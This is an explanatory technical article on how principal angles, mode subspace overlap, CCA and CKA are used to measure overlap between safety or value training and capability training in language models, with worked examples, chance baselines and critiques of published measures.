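# Subspace similarity measures for diagnosing interference between value training and capabilities

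## What does it mean for value training and capabilities to interfere?

Subspace similarity measures are numbers that describe how much two sets of directions inside a neural network overlap. Researchers apply them to language models partly to predict when one stage of training will damage what an earlier stage taught. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further for particular skills and conduct. Every stage changes the same weights, the billions of adjustable numbers the model uses to compute its output. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can therefore make it worse at mathematics, and later training can make it refuse less. If this happens because the two stages change the weights along shared directions, measuring the overlap should give some warning.

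Value training is fine-tuning (further training of an already capable model, usually on a small dataset) meant to give the model certain values or conduct. It includes refusal training; preference training, where the model learns which answer in a pair people preferred; and character training, which aims at a settled set of traits. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) reorganises the company's public description of how its models should behave around five values. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

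Most published tests of interference train a model to refuse harmful requests and count refusals, which is much narrower than value training. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) is an exception. Its experiments include training a Qwen model to value power less, but the "tax" in its title refers to changes in the model's other values, not its skills.

### The two outcomes

The alignment tax is capability loss caused by value training, meaning a drop in performance on tasks the model could do before. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the tax as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards.

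In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured a large loss of reasoning ability after safety training. They took s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion weights that already reasoned step by step before answering, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a short, fixed line of thought and a flat refusal. The share of harmful answers to 1,000 test questions fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. Average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, which is lower than the 40.8% scored by the ordinary chat model that s1.1 was derived from.

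The refusal data taught the model to think briefly, which may explain some of that drop, since a model that stops thinking will fail hard mathematics problems even if it has forgotten no mathematics. A second dataset, with long lines of thought before each refusal, lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points but left harmful answers at 30.8%, so the two taxes are hard to compare. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes measuring the tax at a fixed safety level, which would make such cases comparable.

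How much value training appears to harm capabilities also depends on which tests are used. Sun, Zhang and colleagues put Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, through two rounds of safety training. Its score for following precise instructions fell from 67.3 to 43.3, but its score on a broad knowledge exam fell only from 71.1 to 69.0, and its score on a graduate-level science test rose by four points.

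Safety loss is the opposite case, in which later training makes a model comply with more harmful requests or refuse fewer of them. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Llama model on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a harmless collection of everyday instructions and answers. Before this training, the model complied with 0.7% of 288 harmful requests. Afterward, it complied with 59.0%, 34.4% and 47.2% in three runs that differed only in their random seed. After the same amount of training on school mathematics problems, compliance was 0.3% in every run.

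Any measure computed only from the dataset and the starting model gives the same number for all three runs, so it cannot closely predict the result of a single run when results vary from 34% to 59%.

Researchers often report safety loss as a change in the attack success rate. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines this rate as the share of a fixed set of harmful prompts to which the model gives an answer that a judge, in this case another language model, labels unsafe. Cao and colleagues' compliance rates and Huang and colleagues' harmful scores are similar measures, but the papers use different prompts and judges, so 30% in one may not be equivalent to 30% in another.

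### What there is to compare

Three kinds of object carry the directions that researchers compare.

A weight update is a model's weights after a round of training minus its weights before, so it can be computed only once the training is over.

A gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the error on a dataset rises as that weight increases. Researchers can compute it from a small sample of the data before any training, but it describes only the effect of small changes to the current weights.

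Activations are the vectors a model computes inside its layers, and they depend on which inputs the researcher feeds in. They are in a different space from the weights, typically one with thousands of dimensions rather than billions.

Comparing large matrices entry by entry is not very informative, so researchers reduce each one to its main directions. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which factorises a matrix into orthogonal directions ranked by how much of the matrix each accounts for. Take a toy weight update for a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

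$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\4.5&4.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-1.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Every column of the first piece is a multiple of (1, 3), and every column of the second is a multiple of (3, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 3). The squared entries of the whole update add up to 50, with 45 from the first piece and 5 from the second, so the direction (1, 3) accounts for 90% of the update. The singular values are the square roots of 45 and 5, about 6.7 and 2.2.

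The column directions, scaled to length one, are the left singular vectors, which describe how the layer's output moves. The row directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), give the right singular vectors, which describe the inputs that produce the movement. An input of (1, 1) shifts the output by (3, 9), while (1, −1), an input of the same length, shifts it by only (3, −1). The row directions also link weights to activations, because an update changes a layer's output only for inputs with some component along them.

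The top *k* left singular vectors define a subspace, the set of all combinations of those *k* directions. For the toy update with *k* = 1, it is the line through the origin and (1, 3). To find a vector's projection onto that line, we first take its inner product with the line's unit direction, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. We then multiply the unit direction by that number. The vector (4, 2) has an inner product of about 3.16 with the unit direction, so its projection is (1, 3). The remainder, (3, −1), is at right angles to the line. The projection keeps half of the vector's squared length, 10 out of 20.

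If the columns of a matrix $U_k$ are *k* orthogonal unit directions, multiplying by $U_kU_k^\top$ projects onto the subspace they span. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) projects whole weight updates this way and reports the fraction of squared length that remains as the energy-kept ratio. The paper's text mentions right singular vectors at one point, but its equations use the left ones, and anyone repeating the work should follow the equations. Comparing two subspaces of several dimensions takes a list of angles, called the principal angles, instead of a single angle.

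Many of the experiments use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that restricts each weight update to a low-rank matrix, which has few nonzero singular values. Cao and colleagues set the rank to 16 for LoRA, so each update has at most 16 directions to compare, while full fine-tuning could produce thousands.

### Why shared directions should matter

The case for all this rests on a short piece of calculus. Let $L_c$ be the loss function for some capability, that is, the error score that training on that capability would push down. (Capability loss, the drop in test performance, is what one expects to see when this score rises.) Let $g_c$ be its gradient. If a small update $\Delta$ moves weight *i* by $\Delta_i$, the error score changes by about the slope for that weight times $\Delta_i$. Adding up over all the weights gives an inner product:

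$$L_c(\theta+\Delta)-L_c(\theta)\approx\langle g_c,\Delta\rangle=\|g_c\|\,\|\Delta\|\cos\varphi$$

Here $\theta$ is the current weights and $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradient and the update. One step of value training moves the weights against its gradient $g_v$, so $\Delta=-\eta g_v$ with step size $\eta$, and the capability's error score changes by $-\eta\langle g_c,g_v\rangle$. The step therefore improves the capability when the inner product of the two gradients is positive and harms it when the inner product is negative. If the gradients are at right angles, the step has no effect on the capability, to first order. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for how much one step of safety training degrades reasoning.

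Suppose a model has two weights, with a capability gradient of (2, 1) and a value gradient of (−1, 1). The inner product of the gradients is −1. A value-training step of size 0.1 moves the weights by (0.1, −0.1) and raises the capability's error score by about 0.1. A step twice as long raises it by about 0.2, though the angle between the gradients is the same.

So an angle alone cannot give the size of the damage, even if a geometric theory of the alignment tax starts from one. A subspace also leaves out the sign of an update, because an update and its exact opposite span the same line, even though one helps wherever the other harms. A high overlap therefore means that two kinds of training can strongly affect each other, for better or worse.

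Two methods for reducing the tax differ in whether they keep helpful overlap. Sun, Zhang and colleagues compute gradients on small sets of general data, treat all combinations of them as a capability subspace, and remove the part of each safety gradient that lies inside it. This removes helpful overlap as well as harmful overlap. Sun, Liu and colleagues remove the shared component only when the inner product is negative. With their full method, a 7-billion-weight reasoning model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average over five capability tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. One more wrong answer on the 30-problem mathematics competition among those five tests would lower the average by about as much.

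Not all of this can be credited to the inner product, because the method also mixes reasoning problems into the safety training. With the same recipe but no projection, the model scored 90.6 on a standard mathematics test, compared with 93.1 with the projection and 92.8 before any safety training. First-order conflict therefore seems to lower the score by a couple of points. Sun, Zhang and colleagues list gradient interference as one of several sources of the tax, along with the choice of data, poorly specified objectives, the calibration of refusals, optimiser settings and the sensitivity of benchmarks.

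The formula also holds only for small steps. For larger steps it needs a second term, $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature, of the error score. This term can dominate even for modest updates, because a model trained thoroughly on a capability is near a minimum of its error score, where the gradient is close to zero. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that current defences against safety loss are insufficient because they ignore curvature.

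Computing $H$ in full is infeasible for a large model, so researchers often use the Fisher information $F$ instead. This matrix describes how strongly a small weight change in each direction alters the model's output probabilities, and it can be estimated from gradients. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here the outputs of two models on the same prompts. For a small update $\Delta$, it is roughly $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, so researchers can use $F$ to predict how much the update will change the model's behaviour, then check the prediction by running both models and measuring the KL divergence.

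### How to score a prediction

Testing a measure means computing it for many training runs and comparing its values with the outcome for each model. Spearman correlation (ρ) compares the ranking of runs by the measure with their ranking by outcome. It is 1 when the rankings match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a fitted formula, often a straight line, accounts for. On runs not used for fitting, it is negative when the formula predicts worse than guessing the average every time.

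Both statistics can be high by chance in small samples. Huang and colleagues compared three reasoning models built from the same chat model, with science scores of 49.5, 55.6 and 58.6 and harmful scores of 29.5, 50.7 and 60.4. They remark that harm seems to rise in proportion to reasoning accuracy, and these figures give a ρ of exactly 1 and a linear R² above 0.99. But three models in random order would give a ρ of 1 one time in six, and because a line can fit any two points exactly, only the third point tests whether the relationship is linear.

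## How do principal angles measure the overlap of two subspaces?

Two subspaces of several dimensions can be closely aligned along some directions but not others. Principal angles measure this alignment one pair of directions at a time, with one direction from each subspace, so there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions.

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. We find each later angle the same way, using only the directions in each subspace that are perpendicular to those already chosen from it, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and an angle of 90° means that the remaining parts of the two subspaces are perpendicular to each other.

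### Computing the angles

Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*, showed how to get the whole list without searching. Let the columns of $Q_A$ be an orthonormal basis of the first subspace, meaning perpendicular directions of length one, and let $Q_B$ be the same for the second. Multiply the transpose of one by the other and take the SVD of the product:

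$$M=Q_A^\top Q_B=Y\,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_q)\,Z^\top$$

The singular values of $M$ are the cosines of the principal angles. To see why, we can write a unit vector in the first subspace as $Q_Ay$ and one in the second as $Q_Bz$, where $y$ and $z$ are also unit vectors. Their inner product is $y^\top Mz$, whose largest possible value is the largest singular value of $M$. The columns of $Q_AY$ and $Q_BZ$ are the matched directions, which may not be unique even though the angles are.

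For weight updates and gradients the bases come almost free, since the top *k* singular vectors of a matrix are already orthonormal.

Small angles are hard to compute accurately from their cosines, because cosine barely changes near 0°. In bf16, a common number format with 8 significant bits, the cosine of any angle below about 3.6° rounds to 1. Björck and Golub instead compute small angles from their sines, which are the singular values of what remains of $Q_B$ after subtracting its projection onto the first subspace.

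Here is an example in four dimensions. Let $P$ be the plane containing the first two axes, $e_1$ and $e_2$. Compare it with two other planes: $Q$, which contains $e_1$ and $e_3$, and $R$, which contains $(e_1+e_3)/\sqrt2$ and $(e_2+e_4)/\sqrt2$. The matrices of inner products are

$$M_{PQ}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{PR}=\begin{pmatrix}0.707&0\\0&0.707\end{pmatrix}$$

so the angles are 0° and 90° for the first pair, and 45° and 45° for the second. $P$ and $Q$ have one direction in common and are otherwise perpendicular. $P$ and $R$ have no direction in common, but every direction in $R$ is 45° away from $P$.

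### Turning the list into one number

Researchers usually report a single summary of the angles. The common ones do not all separate these two pairs of planes:

| Summary | Formula | *P* and *Q* (0°, 90°) | *P* and *R* (45°, 45°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest angle | $\theta_1$ | 0° | 45° |
| Mean angle | $\frac1q\sum\theta_i$ | 45° | 45° |
| Geodesic distance | $\sqrt{\sum\theta_i^2}$ (radians) | 1.57 | 1.11 |
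| Projection (chordal) distance | $\sqrt{\sum\sin^2\theta_i}$ | 1 | 1 |
| Mode subspace overlap (MSO) | $\frac1q\sum\cos^2\theta_i$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path that rotates one subspace into the other. A single large angle increases it more than two moderate ones do, so $P$ and $Q$ are further apart by this measure. The smallest angle gives the opposite ranking because it depends only on the best-matched direction. The smallest angle is the relevant measure if one shared direction is enough to do damage, but MSO seems more natural if damage adds up over all the shared directions.

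MSO and the projection distance *d* carry the same information, since MSO equals $1-d^2/q$. *LoRA* (2021), by Hu and colleagues, uses MSO under the name normalized subspace similarity and relates it to the projection distance, but the conversion formula in its appendix contains a misprint that would give identical subspaces a score of 1/*q* instead of 1. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) uses the MSO formula as a goodness of fit for canonical correlation analysis, so comparing papers requires checking the formula rather than relying on the name.

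The mean angle can rank pairs of subspaces differently from MSO. Two subspaces with principal angles of 30° and 90° have the same mean angle as two with angles of 60° and 60°, but their MSO is 0.375 rather than 0.25.

The energy-kept ratio, which Ponkshe and colleagues report alongside MSO, compares a subspace with a whole update. If the update has singular values $s_i$ and left singular vectors $u_i$, and $P_k$ projects onto a *k*-dimensional subspace, the ratio is

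$$\mathcal E_k=\frac{\sum_i s_i^2\,\|P_ku_i\|^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The fraction of an update's energy that a projection keeps is an average of squared cosines, weighted towards the update's stronger directions. For example, if an update has left singular vectors $e_1$ and $e_3$ with singular values 3 and 1, projecting it onto the plane $P$, which contains $e_1$ and is orthogonal to $e_3$, keeps 9/10 of its energy. If the singular values are swapped, the projection keeps only 1/10. The MSO between $P$ and the update's top two directions is 0.5 in both cases, because MSO weights the two directions equally.

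A plain average over layers has the same problem, because it counts a barely changed matrix as much as a heavily changed one. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) weights each matrix's overlap by the size of its update.

### What unrelated subspaces score

Unrelated subspaces still overlap somewhat, and they overlap more when they fill more of the space. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) derives how much they overlap on average. Each direction in an orthonormal basis of a *d*-dimensional space is scored by the squared length of its projection onto a *k*-dimensional subspace. These *d* scores always add up to *k*, so a direction picked at random scores *k*/*d* on average.

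MSO averages such scores over the directions of the smaller subspace, so its expected value for random subspaces is the larger dimension divided by *d*. When *d* is 4,096, this is 0.016 if the larger subspace has 64 dimensions and 0.25 if it has 1,024. An MSO of 0.2 would be more than ten times chance in the first case and below chance in the second. The energy-kept ratio also has a chance level of *k*/*d*, whatever the update's singular values.

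Other variants need their own baselines. *GCPO* (2026) counts the part of an update that falls in either a left or a right *k*-dimensional subspace, and derives the chance level. For a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, it works out at

$$\frac{k}{m}+\frac{k}{n}-\frac{k^2}{mn}$$

For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, this gives 0.031 at *k* = 64 and 0.44 at *k* = 1,024, nearly double the one-sided values.

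The smallest angle also has a chance level, and it is below 90°. Random matrix theory predicts about 76° for two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, and about 30° for two random 1,024-dimensional ones.

Fine-tuning updates can easily overlap more than random subspaces do, however, even when they come from different kinds of data. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code. He compared runs using the top 16 left singular vectors of each matrix's update and averaged the overlap over matrices. Random subspaces score 0.04. Updates from different kinds of data scored 0.20 to 0.22, while two instruction runs with different seeds and data samples scored 0.32.

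In that experiment, the useful part of the 0-to-1 scale runs roughly from 0.2 to 0.32. Altaf attributes the overlap between unrelated datasets to directions that fine-tuning uses in general. So even if safety training and mathematics training overlap at five times the random level, the overlap may not be specific to either.

The remedy is to compare with other fine-tuning runs as well as with random subspaces. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* does something similar for models trained on the outputs of different "teacher" models. It divides the overlap between updates with different teachers by the overlap between updates that differ only in their data.

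### How many directions to keep

All of these numbers depend on *k*, the number of singular vectors the researcher keeps. One option is to fix *k*, as *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) does. It compares gradients by the mean angle between their top 128 right singular vectors and reports qualitatively stable results for *k* from 64 to 256.

Another option is to keep as many directions as it takes to reach a chosen share of the matrix's energy. Ponkshe and colleagues do this for MSO, so *k* can differ between the two updates. But a high threshold can produce a very large subspace. In Altaf's instruction-tuned Qwen model, reaching 90% of an update's energy required 54% of all available directions on average.

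For a square matrix with 896 rows, that would be about 485 directions, and the chance level of MSO would be 0.54. Two such subspaces must also intersect, because 485 + 485 is 74 more than 896. At least 74 of the principal angles are therefore 0°, regardless of what the two models learned. At full rank, the comparison is uninformative because both matrices span the entire space. *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation* (2025) notes that the Grassmann distance between the subspaces of two full-rank square matrices is always zero for this reason.

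Ponkshe and colleagues sweep over thresholds and plot the chance level next to each result. That seems the safest practice, since a conclusion that holds only at one *k* is hard to trust.

LoRA updates pose the opposite problem because they change the weights along only a few directions. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, computed the similarity between LoRA safety updates and the original weights at several values of *k*. The similarity was close to zero when *k* was at most the LoRA rank and rose substantially when *k* exceeded it. The extra singular vectors have singular values of practically zero, so the update does almost nothing along them, and the rise is not evidence of interference.

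### Containment and sign

Because MSO divides by the smaller dimension, it reaches 1 whenever the larger subspace contains the smaller one. If a rank-8 safety update lies within a 1,024-dimensional capability subspace, the MSO is 1, even though 1,016 of the capability directions are perpendicular to the update. Dividing by the larger dimension would give about 0.008.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. If the worry is that the safety update falls on directions the capability uses, 1 is a reasonable value to report, but it doesn't mean that the two kinds of training do the same thing. Hu and colleagues measured containment. They trained GPT-3 with LoRA at ranks 8 and 64 and calculated how much of the rank-8 run's top directions lay inside the rank-64 run's. In the layer they examined, the top direction overlapped by more than 0.5 and the others did not overlap significantly,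 which they took as evidence that a very low rank is enough.

MSO is also unaffected by sign, as any comparison of subspaces must be, and this is a more serious limitation for studying interference. Ponkshe and colleagues include the negated alignment update in their comparisons as a stand-in for harmful training, but negating an update does not change its MSO with another update.

Altaf's experiments show that the overlap between two updates can be almost the same whether or not both models learned a preference. He trained one model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. He trained a control on the same pairs but swapped the labels in a random half, which left no net preference to learn. On new pairs, the real model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and the control 51%. Yet their updates overlapped by 0.27, compared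 with 0.28 between two real DPO runs.

The ordinary cosine between the updates, which treats each matrix as one long vector, keeps the sign. It was 0.084 between the two real runs and 0.040 between the first real run and the control. This gap probably understates the difference, because the control used all of the first run's training pairs, while the two real runs shared only 16% of theirs. The second real run shared the same 16% with the control, and their cosine was 0.001.

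### Left or right singular vectors

The cosine also differs from MSO in using both sides of each matrix. For two updates with singular values $s_i$ and $t_j$, left singular vectors $u_i$ and $u'_j$, and right singular vectors $v_i$ and $v'_j$, the inner product is

$$\langle\Delta_1,\Delta_2\rangle=\sum_{i,j}s_i\,t_j\,(u_i^\top u'_j)(v_i^\top v'_j)$$

A pair of directions contributes to the inner product of two updates only if it matches on both the left and the right. Two updates can have identical left subspaces, and so a left MSO of 1, while their right subspaces are perpendicular. These updates change a layer's output in the same directions but in response to different inputs, and their inner product is zero.

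The choice of side depends on the question. The right singular vectors, on the input side, are relevant to whether safety training will change how the model processes mathematics problems, while the left singular vectors are relevant to whether two updates write to the same output directions. Altaf found the same ordering of runs on both sides, but runs on different data overlapped less on the right than on the left.

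The overlap expected by chance can also differ between the left and right sides. Some matrices in his Qwen model have 4,864 outputs and 896 inputs, so two random sets of 16 directions overlap by about 0.003 on the left (output) and 0.018 on the right (input).

LoRA stores each update as a product $\Delta W=BA$ of two thin matrices and starts training from random values of $A$, so even similar updates can have a low cosine. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, point out that two LoRA updates driven by identical gradients from different random starts would have an expected cosine of about the rank divided by the input dimension. For their rank-8 updates to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this was 0.0018. The average cosine they measured between updates trained on different Wikipedia articles was 0.0066, which is nearly four times as high but looks negligible if similar updates are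 expected to score near 1. A near-zero cosine between LoRA updates is therefore weak evidence that the updates do different things.

Comparing the factors $A$ or $B$ entry by entry is worse, because for any invertible matrix $R$, the factors $BR$ and $R^{-1}A$ give exactly the same update as $B$ and $A$ (*Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, 2025). This remixing does not change the subspace that each factor spans, so it does not affect MSO between full factors. But it does change the ranking of directions within a factor. Hu and colleagues took the SVD of $A$ alone, but the top few directions should come from the SVD of the product $BA$.

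### When the directions themselves are unstable

Singular vectors are well determined only when their singular values are well separated. Consider two matrices that differ by 0.01 in every entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0\\0&0.99\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0.01\\0.01&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have singular values of 1.01 and 0.99. The first matrix's top singular vector is (1, 0), and the second's is (1, 1) scaled to length one, which is 45° away. The MSO between these nearly identical matrices is 0.5 with *k* = 1 and 1 with *k* = 2.

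The Davis–Kahan theorem, which Wedin extended to singular vectors, says when this can happen. Let *g* be the gap between the *k*th and (*k*+1)th singular values of a matrix, and let ε be the size of a perturbation, measured by its largest singular value. If ε is smaller than *g*, then

$$\sin\theta_{\max}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{g-\varepsilon}$$

where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the top-*k* subspaces before and after the perturbation. A wide gap keeps the subspace in place. When the gap is less than twice the perturbation, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. In the example the gap is 0.02 and the perturbation is about 0.014.

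*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* recommends comparing subspaces instead of individual singular vectors, because vectors with close singular values can swap places. Comparing subspaces helps only if both vectors are inside the cut-off. If they swap across the cut-off, one direction leaves the subspace and another enters.

Altaf describes the singular values of fine-tuning updates as a few large ones followed by a long, slowly falling tail. A cut-off in the tail will usually fall between two nearly equal values, so different random seeds or batches of data could give noticeably different subspaces even if the model learned much the same thing. It is better to cut at a visible gap if there is one. Either way, it is worth measuring the overlap between repeated runs of the same training, because that is the highest score one can reasonably expect from two different kinds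 of training.

### Why the largest inner product is not enough

Mou and colleagues instead compute the matrix of inner products between the top right singular vectors of the safety update and those of the original weights, normally eight of each, and use its largest entry as their measure of similarity. Björck and Golub also start with a matrix of inner products, $M$, but then compute its SVD. Without that step, the result depends on which basis the researcher uses for each subspace.

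Take a plane with the basis $e_1,e_2$, and compare it with itself in a basis turned by 45°:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.707&-0.707\\0.707&0.707\end{pmatrix}$$

Both singular values are 1, so both principal angles are 0° and the MSO is 1, as it should be for identical subspaces. The largest entry is only 0.707. For two identical *r*-dimensional subspaces, each column of $M$ has length one, so its largest entry is at least $1/\sqrt r$ in size, and exactly that when all the entries are equally large. With *r* = 8, using the largest entry as the measure can therefore give two identical subspaces a similarity of 0.35.

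The SVD supplies a particular basis, so the largest entry is not arbitrary as long as the singular values are distinct. It then measures how well the best-matched pair of individual singular vectors agrees, which is less informative than how well the subspaces agree. It is also unstable when singular values are close, for the reasons above.

The largest entry can never exceed the largest cosine, so a high value means that the subspaces have close directions, but a low value doesn't rule them out. If no entry of an 8-by-8 matrix is larger than 0.1, the MSO is at most 0.08, which rules out broad overlap. The largest cosine could still be as high as 0.8, which would put one pair of directions just 37° apart. Computing the singular values of $M$ gives the cosines directly and takes almost no time for a matrix of that size.

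## How do CKA, CCA and Procrustes compare two sets of activations?

Researchers compare two models' activations by giving both models the same inputs and recording the output of one layer in each. This gives two matrices, *X* and *Y*, with one row per input and one column per neuron (one entry of the activation vector). They subtract each column's mean so that adding a constant to a neuron's activations doesn't affect the comparison.

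Most common similarity scores were designed to compare networks trained separately. The seventh neuron in one such network need not correspond to the seventh neuron in the other, so a useful score must stay the same when the neurons are reordered. Most of these scores also stay the same under much larger changes, which is a problem when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

Here is a made-up example with two neurons and four prompts:

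| Prompt | Base model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| English, harmless | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (−1, 3) |
| French, harmful | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (1, −3) |
| French, harmless | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) | (−1, −3) |

In the base model, the first neuron encodes the prompt's language, and the second encodes, more weakly, whether the prompt is harmful. In model A, fine-tuning has reversed the harm signal for French prompts. In model B, the two neurons have swapped roles.

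### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the neurons in *X* and a weighted sum of the neurons in *Y* that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each neuron is a column with one number per input, so the neurons in *X* span a subspace of a space with one dimension per input, as do the neurons in *Y*. The correlations $\rho_1,\rho_2,\dots$ are the cosines of the principal angles between these two subspaces.

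The usual summary is the mean squared correlation. If $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are orthonormal bases for the columns of the two matrices, and *p* is the number of neurons in the narrower layer, then

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac1p\sum_i\rho_i^2=\frac{\|Q_Y^\top Q_X\|_F^2}{p}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is the MSO formula, applied in the space of inputs. Between the base model and model A, the language pattern has a correlation of 1 and the harm pattern has a correlation of 0, so the score is 0.5. Between the base model and model B it is 1.

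CCA depends only on the column subspace, so it stays the same under any invertible linear map of the neurons, even one that stretches some directions a thousandfold. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue that this invariance is too permissive, and prove that a score with it cannot tell representations apart once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With 4,096 neurons and 2,000 prompts, CCA will normally give 1 for any two models. Even with 10,000 prompts, two sets of random activations would score about 0.41, by the chance formula for MSO.

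Two variants try to reduce the influence of minor directions. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), introduced by Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) in *SVCCA*, keeps only each matrix's largest principal components, enough to account for a chosen share of the variance, and then applies CCA to them. Raghu and colleagues describe it as invariant to affine maps, which are linear maps plus a shift. Kornblith and colleagues point out that this is true only if the map leaves the retained subspace unchanged, and stretching a minor direction can bring it above the cut-off. In the example, the harm pattern has 10% of the variance, so SVCCA gives model A a score of 0.5 with a 99% threshold and 1 with a 90% threshold.

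Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, keeps every direction but takes a weighted average:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle|$$

Here $h_i$ is the *i*th canonical pattern over the inputs, scaled to length one, and $x_j$ is the *j*th neuron of *X*. For model A the weights are 6 and 2, which gives a score of 0.75. The weights come from only one model, so swapping *X* and *Y* can change the score. Rotating the neurons of *X* can also change it, because each weight is a sum of absolute values over neurons.

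### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts by comparing inputs with one another inside each model. The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs. Linear CKA, the most common version, is the cosine between this matrix and $YY^\top$, with each treated as one long vector:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle XX^\top,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

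To see what this measures, write the SVD of *X* as $\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,u_iv_i^\top$. Each $u_i$ is a pattern over the inputs, each $v_i$ is a direction over the neurons, and $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance of that principal component. The directions $v_i$ are orthonormal, so they cancel when we multiply *X* by its transpose:

$$XX^\top=\sum_i\lambda_i\,u_iu_i^\top$$

Doing the same for *Y*, with variances $\mu_j$ and patterns $u'_j$, and using the fact that the inner product of $u_iu_i^\top$ and $u'_ju'^\top_j$ is $(u_i^\top u'_j)^2$, we get the formula that Kornblith and colleagues use to explain the score:

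$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i^\top u'_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Linear CKA is a sum of squared cosines between principal components, weighted by the product of their variances. If all the variances are equal and the layers have the same width, it equals the mean squared CCA correlation.

The weights make CKA insensitive to changes in low-variance directions. In the example, $\lambda$ is 36 for language and 4 for harm. Model A keeps the first pattern and replaces the second with one at right angles to it, so its CKA with the base model is 36²/(36² + 4²), or 0.988. The harm pattern accounts for 10% of the variance but only 1.2% of the score.

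In a larger and more worrying example, one component has half of the variance and another 100 components share the other half equally. If fine-tuning replaces all 100 with unrelated patterns, CKA is still 0.99.

Kornblith and colleagues weighted by variance because they observed that networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components, and they wanted a score that could detect this. They trained ten copies of a 10-layer image classifier from different random starts, then checked, for each layer, whether the most similar layer in another copy was the corresponding one. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 10.6% for mean squared CCA, 11.1% for PWCCA and 15.1% for the better version of SVCCA. For Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, all the scores did reasonably well, and mean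 squared CCA was slightly ahead of linear CKA.

This is good evidence that CKA can match layers across unrelated image networks. It is much weaker evidence that CKA can detect a small but harmful change in a fine-tuned model, because a measure does better on this test if it ignores small differences.

CKA also has a chance level, and it can be high. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. For two layers with *p* neurons each and *n* inputs, it reduces to

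$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{random}}\approx\frac{p}{p+n+1}$$

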